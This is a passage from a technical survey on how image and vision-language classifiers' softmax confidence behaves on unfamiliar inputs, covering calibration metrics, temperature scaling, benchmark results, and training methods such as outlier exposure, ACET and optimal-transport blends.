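Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, found the same shrinking in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with ordinary cross-entropy. They gave its last hidden layer only two features so that they could plot each image as a point, and photographs of house numbers gathered near the origin, where ‖h‖ is close to zero. In larger networks, they found that the vector of output biases had a norm of at most 0.35. With biases that small, a ten-class network would give an image at the origin a confidence below 0.16. *DAVIS* (2026) reports that, for most features, the mean, standard deviation and maximum of the activations were higher on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones.

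The pattern is less dependable in large pretrained models. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, studied 44 ImageNet models and concluded that unfamiliar images do not generally have shorter features. They note that earlier evidence came mostly from simple networks that researchers had trained for unusually long. In one large transformer, feature length varied widely both between and within familiar classes, so an image with short features could still belong to a familiar class. Plain synthetic images, such as solid black, did often produce small activations. Müller and Hein measured feature lengths, not softmax confidence, which could still fall in these models if the cosines do. But the shrinking that Kang and colleagues describe can't fully explain falling confidence in every modern network.

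Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026) point out in *TrustMix* that nothing guarantees that a network's uncertainty will rise on unfamiliar inputs. Their method leaves the trained network unchanged and measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. As that distance grows, the method shifts the output from the network's prediction towards a fallback that the user chooses. They prove that reliance on the network never increases with distance and eventually disappears. However, the guarantee depends on distance in features, so digits with the features of ankle boots would still be classified as boots.

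### Two meanings of "far"

The ReLU theorem concerns inputs multiplied by a large number. Scaling an input lengthens its feature vector but hardly changes the vector's direction once the input is in the network's last linear region. Pearce and colleagues instead use "far" to describe images from an unrelated dataset whose pixel values stay within the normal range. Those images tend to have shorter feature vectors and lower cosines.

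Both effects can occur in the same network. Suppose a ReLU network without biases classifies digits, and the top class's logit leads nine tied rivals. On an image of a digit, the lead is 10 and the confidence is 0.9996. On a picture of a shirt, the lead is only 1 and the confidence is 0.23. Making every pixel of the shirt 100 times brighter raises the lead to 100 and the confidence to almost 1. Kang and colleagues' proof rules out such inputs by limiting their length.

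*Exactness at Inference* also concludes that the two results describe different regimes. It attributes the drift partly to high-dimensional inputs, whose features supposedly fade as the inputs move far from the data. High dimensionality can't be the deciding factor, because Hein and colleagues reached 99.9% confidence by scaling colour images with 3,072 values each. The direction an input moves from the training data matters more than how many values it contains.

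Confidence can also fall but remain very high, as it did when Hendrycks and Gimpel gave their digit network Gaussian noise. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* shows how this can happen with two CIFAR-100 test images, an easy one and one the network got so wrong that the correct class ranked 27th. A measure of the overall level of the logits was 32.49 for the easy image and 14.08 for the hard one, but confidence only fell from 1.0 to 0.998 because the gap between the top two logits was still large enough to keep it close to 1.

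Kang and colleagues show that a network may not decline to answer even when its output drifts all the way to the constant guess. In one experiment, a system earned 1 point for a correct label, lost 4 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same class loses 3.5 points on average, so the best constant choice for a network that predicts points is to decline. That network declined more often as the images became less familiar. An ordinary classifier almost never did, because its constant guess is a list of class frequencies and declining was never a correct label in training.

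If the classes are unbalanced, the constant guess can be confident. Suppose 95% of the scans used to train a medical classifier are healthy. A network that has drifted all the way to the constant guess will classify random static as healthy with 95% confidence. The same output would be well calibrated for scans too blurred to read, provided that 95% of those patients were healthy. *Exactness at Inference* argues that this kind of failure is in one respect more dangerous than an extreme prediction, because a plausible answer arouses less suspicion. A tester who compared the 95% with the uniform ideal of 50% would diagnose overconfident extrapolation, when the network had only repeated the class frequencies in its training data.

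## Comparing confidence across models

When two networks differ in their average confidence on nonsense images, part of the difference may come from how the comparison was set up. *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs* (Krotov and Hopfield, 2017) compared four digit classifiers that differed in one setting, *n*. At low *n* the units respond to fragments shared by several digits, and at high *n* most respond to something like a whole digit. All four classifiers misread between 1.4% and 1.8% of test digits. Krotov and Hopfield then made 1,000 images that looked like speckled noise, by starting from noise and adjusting the pixels until the *n* = 2 classifier was sure of a digit. That classifier's average confidence on them was 98.5%, while the *n* = 20 and *n* = 30 classifiers averaged about 10%, the minimum for ten classes. The same search on the *n* = 30 classifier produced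 images that look like real digits.

The 98.5% depends on a multiplier that Krotov and Hopfield chose. Each output lay between −1 and 1, and they multiplied it by 3.2 before the softmax, which is equivalent to a temperature of about 0.31. With this multiplier, even a perfect output, with 1 for one digit and −1 for the other nine, gives a confidence of only 0.985. They picked 3.2 to match the classifiers' accuracy, and they report that their conclusions hold for any multiplier between 2 and 10 million. When two models' confidences are closer together, giving each model its own multiplier can change which one is more confident.

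### What to hold fixed

Comparing two models' confidence requires testing them on the same unfamiliar inputs, but identical image files can reach two networks in different forms. Some networks take pixel values between 0 and 1, and others take values between −1 and 1. Input sizes also differ. Enlarging a small noise image usually makes neighbouring pixels similar, so the network with the larger input receives smoothed noise instead of static.

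The output function also affects the comparison. A top probability of 0.3 from separate yes-or-no outputs doesn't mean the same as 0.3 from softmax, because the separate outputs don't have to add up to one.

Confidence can change with the set of classes included in the softmax, even when the network and the input stay the same. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a speech recogniser that labelled short stretches of audio with speech sounds. At most moments it confidently predicted a "blank" symbol instead of a sound. They left the blank's logit out of the softmax when measuring confidence, because including it made normal and abnormal audio harder to tell apart.

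### Different numbers of classes

Because top softmax confidence can't fall below 1/K, a confidence of 0.50 is total uncertainty for two classes, but with a thousand classes it is 500 times the minimum. To put the minimum at zero for any number of classes, a tester can calculate

rescaled confidence = (confidence − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K).

This is simple arithmetic, not an established standard, and it solves only part of the problem. The last column of the table gives the confidence when the top logit is 5 higher than every other logit.

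| Classes | Minimum confidence | 0.50 after rescaling | Confidence with a lead of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

A logit lead over every other class that gives near-certainty with two classes can give a confidence of only 0.13 with a thousand, because the remaining probability is spread over many more classes. Rescaling the confidence hardly changes the 0.13.

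Trained networks can make up for this with larger leads. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, measured the median confidence of three classifiers on ordinary images and found it was above 0.99999 with 10 classes, 0.994 with 100 and 0.9996 with 200. Only the 200-class network had started from a strong pretrained model, and they conclude that overconfidence depends on model quality, not on the number of classes. The comparison can't establish this because it covers only three networks, each trained on a different dataset, but it does show that a classifier with more classes isn't always less confident.

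### Ranking and level

AUROC avoids some of these problems because it depends only on the order of the scores. It compares every familiar input with every unfamiliar one:

AUROC = P(familiar scores higher) + ½ P(tie)

Counting a tie as half follows the definition in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026). Suppose three digits get confidences of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60, and two noise images get 0.95 and 0.50. The digit has the higher confidence in four of the six digit-noise pairs, so the AUROC is 67%.

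AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of familiar inputs that pass against the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass, for every possible threshold. A user who has to pick one threshold may care more about a single point on the curve. Bitterwolf and colleagues used the false positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR95), which is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when 95% of familiar ones do. A lower FPR95 is better, and a score with no information about familiarity gives 95%.

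AUROC and FPR95 measure how well confidence ranks familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones, not how high the confidence is. If every familiar input scores 0.99 and every unfamiliar one scores 0.95, AUROC is 100% and FPR95 is zero, even though the classifier is 95% confident on unfamiliar inputs. A ten-class classifier that gives 0.10 to every input has an AUROC of 50%, even though 0.10 is the ideal confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers can use the ranking to tell whether a threshold could catch unfamiliar inputs, but they need the level of confidence to know what happens when a system uses the probabilities directly.

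Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, point out that a perfect AUROC guarantees only that at least one threshold works. In the example above, the threshold must lie between 0.95 and 0.99, and a small error in placing it would let everything through or block everything. They propose another measure, AUTC, which averages the two error rates over all thresholds from 0 to 1. If the score is confidence, the areas reduce to averages:

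AUTC = ½ × (1 − mean familiar confidence + mean unfamiliar confidence)

An AUTC of zero is perfect, and a detector that can't separate the inputs gets 0.5. The example with perfect AUROC gets 0.48, which is nearly as bad. But changing the temperature can change AUTC a great deal, so it lacks AUROC's main advantage.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also criticise choosing a new threshold for each unfamiliar dataset, since a deployed system has only one. They tested two detectors for a CIFAR-10 classifier, each with a single threshold that rejected 5% of familiar images. ODIN, which combines temperature scaling with small changes to the input, missed 4.3% of Tiny ImageNet images but 50.9% of photographed house numbers. SNGP, a network designed to preserve distances between inputs, missed 14.1% of the Tiny ImageNet images and 5.0% of the house numbers, so which detector is better depends on what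 the system will encounter.

FPR95 also depends on which inputs a paper calls "positive". The definition above treats familiar inputs as positive, as *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) does. Other papers treat unfamiliar inputs as positive, and their FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs rejected when the detector rejects 95% of unfamiliar ones. AUROC is the same under both conventions, but the two versions of FPR95 can differ widely.

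### Hendrycks and Gimpel's results

In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel reported both AUROC and mean confidence for networks that classified images, text and speech. Their digit classifier had three layers of 256 units, and their CIFAR classifiers were 40-layer residual networks. The table covers their image and text results, and its last column applies the rescaling formula to their mean confidences.

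| Familiar data (classes) | Unfamiliar data | AUROC | Mean confidence | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits (10) | Uniform noise | 99% | 83% | 0.81 |
| | Gaussian noise | 90% | 91% | 0.90 |
| | Handwritten characters | 96% | 86% | 0.84 |
| | Printed letters | 85% | 92% | 0.91 |
| | Grey photographs | 95% | 87% | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 (10) | Scenes | 95% | 72% | 0.69 |
| | Gaussian noise | 97% | 77% | 0.74 |
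| CIFAR-100 (100) | Scenes | 91% | 56% | 0.56 |
| | Gaussian noise | 88% | 77% | 0.77 |
| Film reviews, good or bad (2) | Product reviews | 95% | 62% | 0.24 |
| | Extracts from critics' reviews | 94% | 63% | 0.26 |
| Newsgroup posts (15) | Five other newsgroups | 75% | 65% | 0.63 |
| Reuters stories (6) | Two other subjects | 92% | 72% | 0.66 |
| Reuters stories (40) | Twelve other subjects | 95% | 47% | 0.46 |
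| Parts of speech in news (45) | Tweets | 80% | 81% | 0.81 |
| | Blogs | 61% | 93% | 0.93 |

The two CIFAR networks were equally confident about Gaussian noise, but the AUROC was 97% for one and 88% for the 100-class network. The 100-class network was probably less confident on its own test images, which it often got wrong, so its confidence separated them from the noise less well. The film-review classifier's 62% confidence on product reviews is fairly close to the 50% of a random guess between two classes, so it isn't a worse failure than the CIFAR-100 network's 56% on scenes.

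High confidence on blogs is not clearly a fault, because the same part-of-speech tags apply to blogs, and Hendrycks and Gimpel note that these blogs were unusually close to the training data. The table doesn't show how often the predicted tags were right.

When recordings were mixed with eight kinds of background noise, such as a train or a restaurant, the speech recogniser's mean confidence was between 52% and 60%, and AUROC was between 98% and 100%. A different speech network's error rate barely changed with added noise, rising from 29.7% to 30.4% on average. Its confidence was a much weaker guide to whether an input was out-of-distribution, with an average AUROC of 80% over the noises and Chinese speech. This makes sense, because an input can be unfamiliar without being harder to classify.

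An extra module trained to tell clean recordings from artificially distorted ones raised that average to 97%. On the digit tests, a similar module raised the average from 93% to 100%, but it was trained partly on digits with added Gaussian noise, so at least one of the tests resembled its training data.

### Overconfidence on familiar inputs

A model that is overconfident on unfamiliar inputs may also be overconfident on ordinary ones. The usual measure on ordinary inputs is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions:

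ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Suppose a classifier makes 60 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95 and gets 48 right, and makes another 40 with an average confidence of 0.65 and gets 26 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15 in the first bin and zero in the second, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.

ECE has no sign, so an underconfident classifier could also score 0.09. Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel out within a bin. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work showing that ECE tends to understate miscalibration for reasons like this. A low ECE also doesn't make confidence informative. Yona and colleagues observe that a classifier whose confidence always equals its overall accuracy is perfectly calibrated but useless. For example, a classifier that is right 90% of the time would also be 90%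 confident about static.

In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that newer networks were more accurate than older ones but worse calibrated. On CIFAR-100, LeNet, a five-layer network from the 1990s, had an ECE of 4.85%, and a 110-layer ResNet had 16.53%. ECE rose when they made networks deeper or wider, added batch normalisation, or used less weight decay (a penalty on large weights), though they did not claim that these changes caused the miscalibration. During the ResNet's training, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the cross-entropy loss on test images got worse, so the network was becoming more accurate while its probabilities were getting worse.

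Fitting a single temperature reduced the ResNet's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. Learning a full matrix of weights to transform the logits instead raised the ECE to 25.49%, probably because the matrix had too many parameters for the small validation set.

Later results suggest that better networks are not always more overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested six ImageNet classifiers and found that the three newest designs (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) were underconfident on familiar images. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 0.094. An older vision transformer was less accurate (81.8%) but better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.038. Fitting a temperature reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the older model's to 0.021.

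The underconfident models' calibration held up better on damaged photographs than that of the older, overconfident networks. As the damage got worse, the underconfident models' accuracy fell faster than their confidence, which cancelled some of their original underconfidence and lowered their ECE. The same change raised the ECE of the overconfident networks. Part of the underconfident models' apparent robustness is therefore luck, because they happened to start out underconfident.

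Hekler and colleagues didn't find out why the newer models are underconfident, and their finding may not apply widely. When they adapted some of the models to medical images, calibration error again rose along with classification error. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still describes miscalibration as usually overconfidence. A model's age is therefore not enough to tell whether it is overconfident or underconfident.

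### What a fitted temperature does to unfamiliar inputs

A temperature fitted on familiar data also changes confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that raising the temperature increases the output's entropy for any input, unless the entropy is already at its maximum. But the fitting procedure picks the temperature that minimizes cross-entropy loss on labelled, familiar examples, so the model's confidence on unfamiliar inputs, such as static, doesn't affect the choice.

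Suppose a ten-class network is given a noise image, and its top logit is 3 points above the other nine, which are tied. Its confidence is then 0.69. If the network is overconfident on familiar images, the temperature fitted to calibrate it might be 2, which lowers its confidence on the noise to 0.33. If the network is underconfident, like ConvNeXt, the fitted temperature will be below 1. A temperature of 0.6 raises its confidence on the noise to 0.94, so improving calibration on familiar images makes the failure on noise look more severe.

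The fit can also go badly wrong if the network gets every calibration example right, which can easily happen with a small calibration set. Mattei and Loureiro show that the loss then keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, which pushes confidence towards 100% on almost every input. As one safeguard, they suggest keeping the temperature at or above 1.

Even for known classes, a fitted temperature can make calibration worse when the images change enough. Hekler and colleagues fitted temperatures on ordinary ImageNet photographs and applied them to damaged ones. At the two most severe levels of damage, EVA's ECE was 0.018 and 0.034 higher with the fitted temperature than without it.

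Temperature never changes the order of the classes for one input, but it can change which of two inputs gets the higher confidence. Suppose a photograph of a known animal gets logits of 20 and 16 for two similar breeds and 0 for eight other classes, while a noise image gets 8 for one class and 0 for the other nine. At temperature 1, the noise image gets the higher confidence, 99.7% against 98.2%. At temperature 4, the photograph does, 70% against 45%.

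| Temperature | Confidence on photograph | Confidence on noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.997 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.858 |

The classifier is more confident on the noise at a temperature of 1, but more confident on the photograph at 2. This reversal can't happen with only two classes, because confidence then depends only on the gap between the two logits. The effect of temperature on AUROC is often small. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), temperature scaling raised the average AUROC over two sets of small photographs from 80.27% to 80.90%.

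Temperature can therefore make two models look different when they are mostly alike. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) calls temperature a confounder that can hide trends between models, and examines results with and without temperature scaling. Doing both would also suit tests on unfamiliar inputs, because unscaled results describe each model as users receive it, while scaling removes much of the difference due to logit size alone.

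### Vision-language models

A vision-language model such as CLIP has no fixed classes. The user supplies a list of labels, and the model measures how well the image matches a sentence containing each one, such as "This is a dog". According to *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026), CLIP then divides each similarity by a scaling factor of 0.01 and applies softmax. CLIP learned this factor, which works like a temperature, during pretraining.

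Suppose a photograph of a wolf has a similarity of 0.28 to "dog", 0.24 to "cat" and 0.18 to "lorry". The table shows how the classifier's confidence depends on the labels and the scaling factor. In the last two rows, "wolf" has a similarity of 0.31 and "hound" has 0.28.

| Labels | Scaling factor | Top label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, cat, lorry | 0.01 | Dog | 0.98 |
| Dog, cat, lorry | 0.1 | Dog | 0.49 |
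| Dog, cat, lorry, wolf | 0.01 | Wolf | 0.95 |
| Dog, cat, lorry, hound | 0.01 | Dog and hound tie | 0.50 |

The model and the image are the same in every row. Adding a near-synonym halves the confidence, although the user learns nothing new about the image.

The label list also determines which images count as out-of-distribution. *NegRefine* (2025) describes the standard test, in which an image is in-distribution if it belongs to one of the listed classes. CLIP probably saw many captioned images of wolves in pretraining, so the wolf in the first row is out-of-distribution only because the user left "wolf" off the list. CLIP's high confidence in "dog" for that image is a different failure from a digit classifier's confidence about clothing, which it has never seen.

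Confidence is hard to compare across some vision-language models even when they use the same labels. CLIP is trained with a softmax that compares captions against one another, while SigLIP, a similar model, is trained to score each image–caption pair separately. *Language as a Label* (2025) reports that SigLIP's scores are flatter as a result and that one shared temperature corrects its confidence less well. Lower softmax confidence from SigLIP may therefore reflect its training objective rather than greater uncertainty about unfamiliar images.

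Prompt tuning adapts CLIP to a task by replacing the words around each label with learned values. According to *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026), the tuned model is underconfident on the classes used for tuning and overconfident on new ones. A single temperature can't fix both, since it raises or lowers all confidences together.

Broad pretraining doesn't guarantee a good ranking either. *COOkeD* (2025) found that CLIP, without further training, was generally good at detecting images very different from the known classes. But when the task was far from its pretraining data, as with photographs of textures, CLIP was very poor at detecting unknown classes that resembled the known ones. A much smaller ResNet-18 trained on textures did far better.

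Models that answer in sentences can also include a confidence level in their answers. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which such models reported nearly 100% confidence in objects that weren't in the picture. These reported figures are not softmax probabilities, so they shouldn't be compared with them.

### Recent benchmark results

Results in tests from 2025 and 2026 vary widely with the images used. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) introduces a test of 655 unfamiliar images found in ImageNet's validation set. It applies 21 detection methods to EVA02-L, a large transformer, and reports the best result for each set. The lowest FPR95 was 16.9% on NINCO and 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD, but 65.0% on the new images, meaning that nearly two thirds of them passed as familiar even with the best method. AUROC alone would have hidden most of this extra difficulty, because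 the best AUROC on the new images was 84.2%, within a point of the best on the hardest older set, while the best FPR95 was 16.8 points worse than on any older set.

The ranking of methods also changes with the network. *DAVIS* compares several detectors on three convolutional ImageNet models and averages FPR95 over five test sets. Plain softmax confidence stayed between 65% and 71% on all three models. SCALE, which adjusts a network's activations before it computes the logits, got about 36% on DenseNet-121 and 37% on MobileNet-v2, but 98.7% on EfficientNet-b0, which is worse than guessing.

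Some high scores come from tuning on the kind of data used in the test. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) fitted detectors to examples from several unfamiliar datasets. They tested each detector on new images from a dataset it had been fitted to, then repeated the test with that whole dataset left out of the fitting. For CIFAR-100 networks, one detector's AUROC fell from 94.5% to 74.7% because it had learned to recognise particular datasets. A simple score that needed no unfamiliar data got 80.8%, so the fitted detector was about 14 points better on a dataset it had been fitted to but 6 points worse on a new one. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation dataset caused no such inflation, which suggests that a temperature can be chosen this way too.

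### Are detectors answering the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scores and larger models won't solve the underlying problem. A classifier's uncertainty is about which of its labels is right, rather than whether the input belongs to any of the classes it was trained on, and training on familiar classes doesn't require the network to learn to detect unfamiliar ones. A network trained to separate cars from trucks may label a dog a truck with high confidence if the dog shares the features it uses to identify trucks.

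Tests showed that a network's uncertainty is an unreliable sign that an image is unfamiliar. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects and could correctly have several labels. Networks were uncertain about these images even though they were familiar, and uncertainty scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. Across 14 models, scores based on the output also had an average FPR95 of over 60%, so most unfamiliar images passed as familiar.

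In one of the examples that Li and colleagues treat as a failure, some of the networks' confidence may have been correct. The networks were as confident on the "striped" class of the Textures dataset as on familiar images, but Bitterwolf and colleagues had found a zebra among the striped images, and ImageNet has a class for zebras.

Errors in detecting unfamiliar images fall slowly as models get larger. For each model, Li and colleagues trained a separate linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, to estimate how well any method using those features could do. Even with features from the largest model, which was pretrained on images from across the internet, the classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 points below perfect. Existing detectors did worse because they have no advance information about which features will matter.

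Another objection applies to methods that average over many plausible networks and treat disagreement between them as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. As the amount of familiar data grows, the networks come to agree, and their disagreement stops being a warning. In one experiment with three classes, detection of unfamiliar images got worse as the training set grew. Training on more photographs of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks can make the networks agree about an image of something else without making that image any more familiar.

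The argument is convincing against treating low confidence as proof that an input is unfamiliar, or high confidence as proof that it is familiar. It would go too far to conclude that confidence carries no information, since an AUROC above 80% is common and far better than chance. The argument also has little bearing on using confidence to measure how severe a failure is. If a classifier calls a dog a truck with 99% probability, a system that acts on any answer above 90% will act on that error, regardless of how well confidence identifies unfamiliar inputs.

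## Training classifiers to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs

The usual training loss does not penalise confidence on unfamiliar inputs such as noise, so several methods add a term that does. These methods can reduce average confidence on noise to the minimum, but sometimes only because the test images were generated in the same way as the noise images used in training. The network has then overfitted to the confidence test, and its low score is little evidence of low confidence on other unfamiliar inputs.

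### A penalty for confidence

Nobody can train a network on every unfamiliar input, so these methods use substitutes, such as noise or photographs from another dataset. The loss has two parts:

loss = average of −ln p(correct class) over familiar examples + λ × average penalty over substitutes

The first part is the usual cross-entropy, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. For a substitute with probabilities p₁ to p_K, two penalties are common:

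| Penalty | Formula | Confidence 0.91, other nine classes 0.01 each | Uniform over ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of the top probability | ln p₍₁₎ | −0.09 | −2.30 |
| Cross-entropy with the uniform distribution | −(1/K) Σ ln pₖ | 4.15 | 2.30 |

Both penalties are lowest when the probabilities are uniform, but they differ when the top probability, p₍₁₎, is close to 1. The slope of the first penalty with respect to the top logit is 1 − p₍₁₎, which is then close to zero. The slope of the second is p₍₁₎ − 1/K, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes this is close to 0.9, so the second penalty pushes the top logit down much more strongly.

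### Training on noise

Hein and colleagues proposed two methods that use the first penalty and fill half of every training batch with noise. They made the noise by smoothing either shuffled training images or random pixels.

The simpler method, CEDA (confidence enhancing data augmentation), penalises confidence on the noise images themselves. ACET (adversarial confidence enhanced training) first searches around each noise image for the point where the network is most confident, and penalises confidence there:

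ACET penalty = max ln p₍₁₎(u), over all images u whose pixels each differ from the noise image by at most 0.3

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the search can change an image greatly. It took 40 small steps per image in training and 200 in testing. The table shows the mean maximum confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10. "Adjusted noise" is the result of the 200-step search.

| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
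|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Adjusted noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| Adversarial examples | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.633 |
| *Test error on CIFAR-10* | *8.87%* | *8.87%* | *8.44%* |

On noise, both methods reached the lowest possible confidence for ten classes, 0.1. But the test noise was generated in the same way as the training noise, and CEDA's confidence went back up to 0.985 when a search could move away from the noise. Hein and colleagues included noise adjusted in this way partly because it can reveal when a method has over-adapted to its training noise.

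ACET did much better on adjusted noise, even though the search was five times as long in testing as in training. But the starting images and distance limit were the same as in training, so the 0.112 shows only that ACET works throughout the region it trained on. Results outside that region were mixed. Confidence on house numbers fell by two thirds, and memorisation can't explain the drop because neither method trained on them. Confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs and classrooms hardly changed. Hein and colleagues note that confidence is harder to reduce on images whose structure resembles the familiar ones.

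Networks trained on other datasets mostly showed the same pattern. The digit classifier was an exception, because CEDA alone lowered its confidence on adjusted noise from 1.000 to 0.102, slightly below ACET's 0.162. Testing only on digits would have suggested that the search in ACET was unnecessary.

ACET also fails to prevent high confidence on some valid images. In the scaling experiment described earlier, the ACET network for house numbers still gave more than 95% confidence to 50.2% of the clipped noise images. The figure was 3.4% for CIFAR-10 and zero for digits and CIFAR-100.

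### Training on other datasets

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used real images and text as substitutes. Outlier exposure uses the second penalty in the table above to train a classifier to give uniform probabilities on a large, varied set of examples from outside its classes. They also tried familiar images distorted with noise, but networks quickly memorised these and were no better at recognising other unfamiliar inputs.

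For small photographs, their outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, which has since been withdrawn because it contained offensive images. Their code repository, *outlier exposure* (2019), offers a cleaned subset of 300,000 images as a replacement. The subset excludes images of CIFAR classes, which a CIFAR classifier should recognise confidently, and images of the classes in Places and LSUN, two datasets often used as tests.

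Outlier exposure is still a standard baseline. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network with outliers from Tiny ImageNet and tested it on five other datasets. The share of unfamiliar images that passed as familiar (FPR95) fell from 52.21% to 13.76%, while accuracy barely changed, from 94.84% to 94.51%. On ImageNet, FPR95 fell much less, from 75.23% to 61.94%.

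Their own method, RecOE, lowered these figures further, to 4.36% and 36.32%. RecOE finds the main directions in which the features of familiar images vary, does the same for the outliers, and scores a new image by which set of directions reproduces its features better. This score isn't softmax confidence, so the results don't measure whether the classifier's probabilities became more sensible.

How well this training works depends heavily on the choice of outliers. When Shen and colleagues used 100 ImageNet classes as familiar data and 800 others as outliers, RecOE's FPR95 was only about 6 points better than that of plain outlier exposure, and its AUROC was 5 points worse. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with outliers from Tiny ImageNet classes. The network got better at detecting most unfamiliar datasets, but not handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs.

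Li and colleagues found a similar limit when they added an explicit "unfamiliar" class. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the unfamiliar class, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

In *Margin-bounded Confidence Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2024) found that even on photographs, CIFAR-100 networks trained with outlier exposure were still more confident on some unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. They add another term to the loss to try to keep a margin between the two groups' confidences.

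### Training on blended images

In *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples Against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (January 2026), Tang, Du and colleagues use images that resemble the training images as substitutes for unfamiliar inputs. They look for places where a small step would lead from one training image to a very different one, and create blends there.

An autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, first turns each training image into a code yᵢ. For small images, the code has 256 numbers.

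The next step uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. Tang and colleagues spread random points evenly through the space of codes and assign every point z to the code with the largest value of

yᵢ · z + hᵢ

The offset hᵢ changes the size of the region belonging to a code. The offsets are adjusted until every training image has an equal share of the points.

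The assignment jumps from one training image to another where two regions meet. Tang and colleagues measure each jump by the angle between the two codes and keep the 10% of boundaries with the largest angles.

For each of these boundaries, they estimate the centres of the two regions, draw a random point, and average the two codes. The weight of the first code is

(1/d₁) / (1/d₁ + 1/d₂),

where d₁ and d₂ are the point's distances from the two centres. If the distances are 2 and 3, the first code gets a weight of 0.6 and the second 0.4. The autoencoder then turns the averaged code back into an image, which often looks like a blurred mixture of two objects.

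Finally, they train a classifier on batches that are half familiar images and half blends, with a penalty that pulls its output on the blends towards uniform. The printed formula for the penalty lacks a minus sign, presumably by mistake, since minimising it as written would reward near-certainty.

An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier was more overconfident on the blends than on the images used in outlier exposure, with an average confidence of 91.29% compared with 84.70%. Choosing the boundaries with the largest angles lowered confidence on unfamiliar images more than choosing boundaries at random or blending images without any boundaries. The geometry therefore seems to help beyond the effect of ordinary blending.

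The table gives mean confidence for CIFAR-10 classifiers in the same study, in percent.

| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET | Outlier exposure | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 97.98 | 96.06 | 96.84 | 96.80 | 95.46 |
| SVHN house numbers | 84.22 | 71.62 | 82.16 | 55.82 | 13.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.98 | 80.18 | 82.36 | 80.94 | 64.79 |
| Classrooms | 77.18 | 60.70 | 65.15 | 68.61 | 30.36 |
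| Textures | 86.28 | 72.47 | 78.58 | 67.66 | 48.75 |
| Uniform noise | 87.45 | 10.04 | 10.00 | 26.20 | 10.00 |
| Other noise | 85.55 | 60.51 | 64.74 | 10.13 | 16.18 |
| Adjusted noise | 98.90 | 43.04 | 10.00 | 91.15 | 26.42 |
| *Test error on CIFAR-10* | *5.79* | *8.55* | *6.87* | *6.80* | *7.52* |

The classifier trained with the optimal-transport method had the lowest confidence on all four sets of unfamiliar photographs, although it had trained on none of them. This is good evidence that what it learned generalizes beyond the blends the method created for training.

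After training on photographs, outlier exposure had a mean confidence of 10.13% on one kind of noise, which is almost the minimum. Its low confidence can't be the result of training on the test noise, but it still doesn't limit the worst case, because a search near random inputs raised the mean to 91.15%. ACET shows the reverse pattern, with 10.00% on adjusted noise, which resembles its training inputs, and 82.36% on CIFAR-100 photographs. The methods would therefore rank in opposite order on these two tests.

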